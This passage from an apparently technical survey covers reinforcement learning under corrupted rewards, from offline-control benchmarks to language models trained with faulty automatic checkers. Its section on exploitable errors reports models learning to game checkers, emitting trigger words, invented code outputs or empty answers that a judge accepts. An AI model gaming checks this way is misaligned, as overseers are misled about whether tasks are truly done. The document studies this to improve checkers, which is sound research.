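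The oracle-based methods of Mandal and colleagues also cover label flips chosen by an attacker in a fixed one-step dataset (H = 1), as well as longer episodes and false trajectories. When only labels can be false, the direct analysis of RLHF gives a rate of √ε under the same kind of partial coverage, which is better than the ε^(1/4) of the method that uses value estimates. For the attack that Yang and colleagues consider, the oracle-based methods would bound the loss in true reward, whereas Trim-K's guarantee concerns the distance from clean DPO.

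The oracle-based methods can handle random and private flips only by treating them as corruption. The loss then does not shrink with more data, and at a flip rate of 27 per cent the methods' bounds would be too loose to be useful. None of the three methods applies online. The interface of Wang, Liu and Jin does, but it assumes honest comparisons. Optimising CVaR would require a different oracle, because the existing ones maximise expected return.

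## Corrupted scalar rewards in neural-network training

Nobody can verify for a large neural network the assumptions that rewards are linear in known features or that a function class is closed under the Bellman operator. Experiments show how trained networks behave without these assumptions, but they test only particular attacks, usually random errors or one fixed rule for changing the data, whereas a theorem covers every attack within its limits.

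### Offline control with false rewards and false next states

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) compared the harm from different kinds of data corruption in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*. They used the same three simulated bodies as the UWMSG tests, with datasets recorded while another learner was training. In 30 per cent of each dataset's transitions, they added random noise, on the scale of one standard deviation, to the state, the action, the reward or the next state. In an adversarial version, they reversed the sign of the rewards and used a trained value function to find damaging changes to the states and actions.

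They ran the learned policies in the clean simulator, with four random seeds each, and scored them on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The table shows the scores averaged over the three bodies.

| Method | False states | False actions | False rewards | False next states | Average | Average, adversarial version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 20.5 |
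| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 13.7 |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 35.5 | 26.6 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| Robust IQL | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 56.2 |

Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards and next states, so corrupting those cannot hurt it, but it never performs well either. EDAC, MSG and CQL are pessimistic methods. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates A, how much better each recorded action is than the state's average value, and imitates that action with weight exp(βA). A false reward can make IQL imitate a recorded action too strongly or too weakly, but it cannot draw the policy towards an unrecorded action. The researchers removed parts of IQL one at a time and found that this weighted imitation contributed more to its robustness than its value estimation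 did.

False next states defeat IQL, which scores only 1.3 on the hopper. Random changes to next states give the regression targets for action values heavy tails, meaning that a few are enormously wrong, and squared errors let those few dominate the fit. Robust IQL makes three changes:

- It rescales states and next states so that no coordinate dominates because of its units.
- It replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a threshold and linear beyond it, so no target can pull on the fit with more than a fixed strength.
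- It trains several action-value networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates. IQL takes the lower of two estimates, which under this attack can send values spiralling downwards.

When all four parts of the data were false at once, the Huber loss contributed the most.

In the tests of filtered policy gradient, an ordinary learner failed when 1 per cent of episodes had false rewards, which were up to 64 times too large. IQL still scored 59 with 30 per cent of its rewards false. The damage therefore depends on more than the fraction of false rewards.

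Yang, Zhong and colleagues also prove a theorem about IQL. Suppose one copy trains on the clean data and another on the corrupted data. The difference in value between their policies is at most the error of the imitation step, which usually shrinks with more data, plus

(2R / (1 − γ)²) · √(Mζ/N),

where R is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor, M is a coverage coefficient that is at least 1, N is the number of records and ζ is the total corruption. A reward that is off by u adds 2u to ζ. The square root is the same as in R-LSVI's bound under partial coverage, but the theorem cannot explain the scores above. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and 30 per cent of the rewards off by 0.1, the bound is at least 4,900, while no policy can lose more than 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem also assumes that training finds the optimal value function, which is the step that false next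 states disrupt in practice. A separate result justifies the Huber loss for heavy-tailed errors, but it requires them to average zero, and an adversary has no reason to respect that.

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a successor called TRACER. It learns a distribution of possible returns for each record instead of a single action value. False records tend to have more spread-out distributions, so TRACER divides part of each record's loss by the exponential of the distribution's entropy, a measure of spread. CW-OFUL and CR-PEVI use similar weights, but theirs depend only on states and actions. The earlier proofs do not cover TRACER's weights because these also depend on the recorded reward, which may be false.

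| What is false in 30 per cent of the data | IQL | UWMSG | Robust IQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, random | 59.1 | 52.8 | 70.5 | 70.4 |
| Rewards, adversarial | 57.8 | 36.4 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| All four parts, random | 20.8 | 8.3 | 23.3 | 28.5 |
| All four parts, adversarial | 15.7 | 5.9 | 17.3 | 20.6 |

TRACER has an advantage when every part of the data is corrupted, though all the scores in that setting are low. When only the rewards are corrupted, it does no better overall than Robust IQL, beating it in three of six comparisons.

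### Language models and automatic checkers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming exercises, and a program checks each answer and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The reward is a number, so the theorems about scalar rewards fit this setting more closely than they fit preference feedback. Each task is a one-step episode.

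Checkers can give a wrong answer a reward of 1 (a false positive) or a right answer a reward of 0 (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. Checkers that compare answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting right answers, for instance by treating 1/2 and 0.5 as different. On MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, one such checker rejected 10.4 per cent of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2 per cent of the right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of the wrong ones.

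The usual training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model samples a group of answers. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

### How random flips shrink the advantage

Let ρ₀ be the rate of false positives and ρ₁ the rate of false negatives. If errors depend only on whether an answer is right, then, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, the expected observed reward is

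ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · r,

where r is the true reward. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ρ₀. The factor that remains, J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, multiplies every expected advantage. For symmetric errors, where chance flips each reward with probability q, it is 1 − 2q.

For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly 25 per cent of the time. The table gives expected values for a large group, before dividing by the standard deviation.

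| Flip rate q | Reward, right answer | Reward, wrong answer | Group average | Advantage, right answer | Advantage, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.35 | +0.45 | −0.15 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 | −0.15 | +0.05 |

A flip rate of 20 per cent shrinks both advantages to 60 per cent of their clean values without changing their signs. Dividing by the standard deviation also preserves the signs, but it lowers the 60 per cent to about 54 per cent because flips make rewards more variable. When the flip rate exceeds 50 per cent, training favours wrong answers.

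Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies over a whole training run. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the step size and σ the standard deviation of the observed rewards, then in the simplest case p changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

When J is positive, p falls towards zero however noisy the rewards are, so random errors slow learning without changing its outcome. When J is negative, p rises towards 1. The derivation assumes small steps, averages over sampled answers and requires the model to answer correctly some of the time at the start. It also leaves out the penalty that many developers use to keep the model close to its starting point. With that penalty, the final accuracy depends on J.

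This conclusion is much more optimistic than the corruption theorems support. Flipping 20 per cent of rewards gives a corrupted fraction ε of 0.2, at which most worst-case bounds guarantee nothing. However, those bounds assume an adversary chooses which rewards to flip.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using about 10,000 Python programming problems. They randomly corrupted unit-test results and trained the model five times per setting, for 1,410 steps each time. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

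| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

At every value of J, learning moved in the direction the theory predicts. The runs were too short to test whether noisy training eventually reaches the accuracy of clean training.

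At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula accounts for this through σ. When 87 per cent of answers are wrong, a checker with many false positives gives most of those a reward of 1, so rewards vary much more than with a checker that rarely accepts anything. With very large groups, learning would start 2.3 times faster under false negatives than under false positives. For the groups of eight used in the experiment, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.25, which is closer to the modest difference in the table. False negatives should do more harm once the model is nearly always right, because they then cause most of the variation in rewards.

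Other experiments disagree about how much random errors matter. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and others reversed all the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. The formula's assumptions only partly cover these errors, because all answers to a question share the same flip. El Mansouri and others flipped rewards independently and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time and used the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so lower final accuracy does not contradict Rad and colleagues. They also left out clipping, GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update, and restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by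 about 6 points.

Zhu and Kang concluded that noisy data is destructive, but they studied a different kind of error. They replaced the reference answers with wrong answers that a model had produced, so the checker rewarded mistakes that models make. Gupta and Joshi report average losses of 1.5 points with 10 per cent of the references replaced and 9.8 points with all of them replaced. The formula for random flips does not apply to such errors, because whether the checker accepts a wrong answer depends on which wrong answer it is.

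### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. They could generate as many new problems as they needed, with known answers, so they could control the checker's errors exactly and still measure true accuracy. They chose problems on which both models began at about 20 per cent accuracy and reached about 90 per cent when trained with a correct checker.

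| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives, at 20 or 50 per cent | Slower learning, usually with a similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects all answers in English | A long delay, after which Qwen answered in Chinese |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
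| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

False negatives, even very common ones, mostly slow training, because the model can find a form of the right answer that the checker accepts. False positives reward the model for producing whatever triggers them. Answers that begin with "Certainly", one of the two trigger words, go on to do the arithmetic properly, but answers containing the other, "python", tend to include a piece of code followed by an invented output, so rewarding that word teaches the model to stop calculating.

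Suppose 5 per cent of a model's answers contain such code and are always wrong, while 20 per cent of its other answers are right. If the checker accepts all the code answers, its false-positive rate is about 6 per cent and J is 0.94, so the formula for random errors predicts learning at nearly full speed. But a code answer always receives a reward of 1, while other answers receive 0.2 on average. The code answers therefore become more common until they replace all the others, and accuracy falls to zero. J stays above zero until the end, because a checker without false negatives cannot have a negative J. When errors depend on the content of the answer, a single error rate is not enough to predict the outcome.

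Egashira and colleagues also modified the checker that accepts answers close to the right one, so that it accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This roughly halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. One-sided acceptance seems to teach the model to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

The corruption theorems do not rule out any of these collapses, because they limit the loss when the corrupted fraction or budget is small, and here training raises the corrupted fraction from a few per cent to nearly 100. Di and Gu's strong adversary can also react to the learner's choices, but its total corruption is limited, while a faulty checker's is not.

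Checkers in real use also have such triggers. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where a language model judged the answers and, by the end of training, 94 per cent of outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another case, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Weak unit tests seem harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined three families of models using tests that let some wrong programs through. The share of false positives did not grow during training, which agrees with the prediction for a positive J. In one run, however, nearly half of the reward that leaked through these tests went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks. Average performance on held-out problems still barely suffered.

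### Correcting the rewards or the checker

If the error rates are known, one can undo their average effect. The backward correction of Cai and colleagues replaces an observed reward r̃ with

(r̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

For symmetric errors, this is the same formula that Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected DPO loss applies to labels. In GRPO, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the correction exactly, so Cai and colleagues pass the corrected values to the update without normalising them again.

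Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It weights accepted answers by ρ₁ and rejected answers by ρ₁ − 1. With 20 per cent false negatives, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while a wrong answer, with 10 per cent false positives, has an average weight of −0.7. Training pushes the model away from wrong answers, which makes right ones more likely, and the average update points in the same direction as with clean rewards. A small language model estimates ρ₁ during training by rechecking a random sample of the rejected answers.

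Cai and colleagues tested both methods on maths problems with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it when the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers, even with the true error rates. No study in the survey had tested either method on false positives that a model can exploit.

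For exploitable errors, researchers have to improve the checker. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty checker and a correct one. When training would otherwise have stopped too early, using the correct checker once every ten steps restored most of the progress. To prevent a collapse, they needed it every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that retraining the judge on known triggers prevented the collapses in the experiment with empty answers, but a new search found other triggers that still fooled it 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

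### Gains from random rewards

Shao and others reported in 2025 that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. This is surprising because a reward that does not depend on the answer has J = 0 and should not improve a model. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and that most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

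*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8 per cent. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in LLaMA or OLMo. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that a model can get better at returning an answer without getting better at solving new problems.

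Shao and others argued instead that clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps Qwen with maths. This is compatible with Rad and colleagues' analysis, in which clipping has only a second-order effect on learning. When J is zero, the main effect vanishes, so a second-order effect could matter. However, later work in the survey calculates that clipping's effect is too small to carry a useful signal, and reports gains in some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes experiments in which random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

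Contamination is the best-supported explanation for the largest gains, since they shrink on new problems, but it may not account for all of them. None of these results can be compared directly with a regret bound, because the bound measures loss in true reward, and a score on memorised problems does not measure how well a model solves problems in general.

The same doubt applies to some of the evidence that training tolerates random flips, because Lv and others measured this tolerance with a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Newly generated problems, such as the sums Egashira and colleagues used, avoid contamination, but their experiments cover only one simple kind of task.
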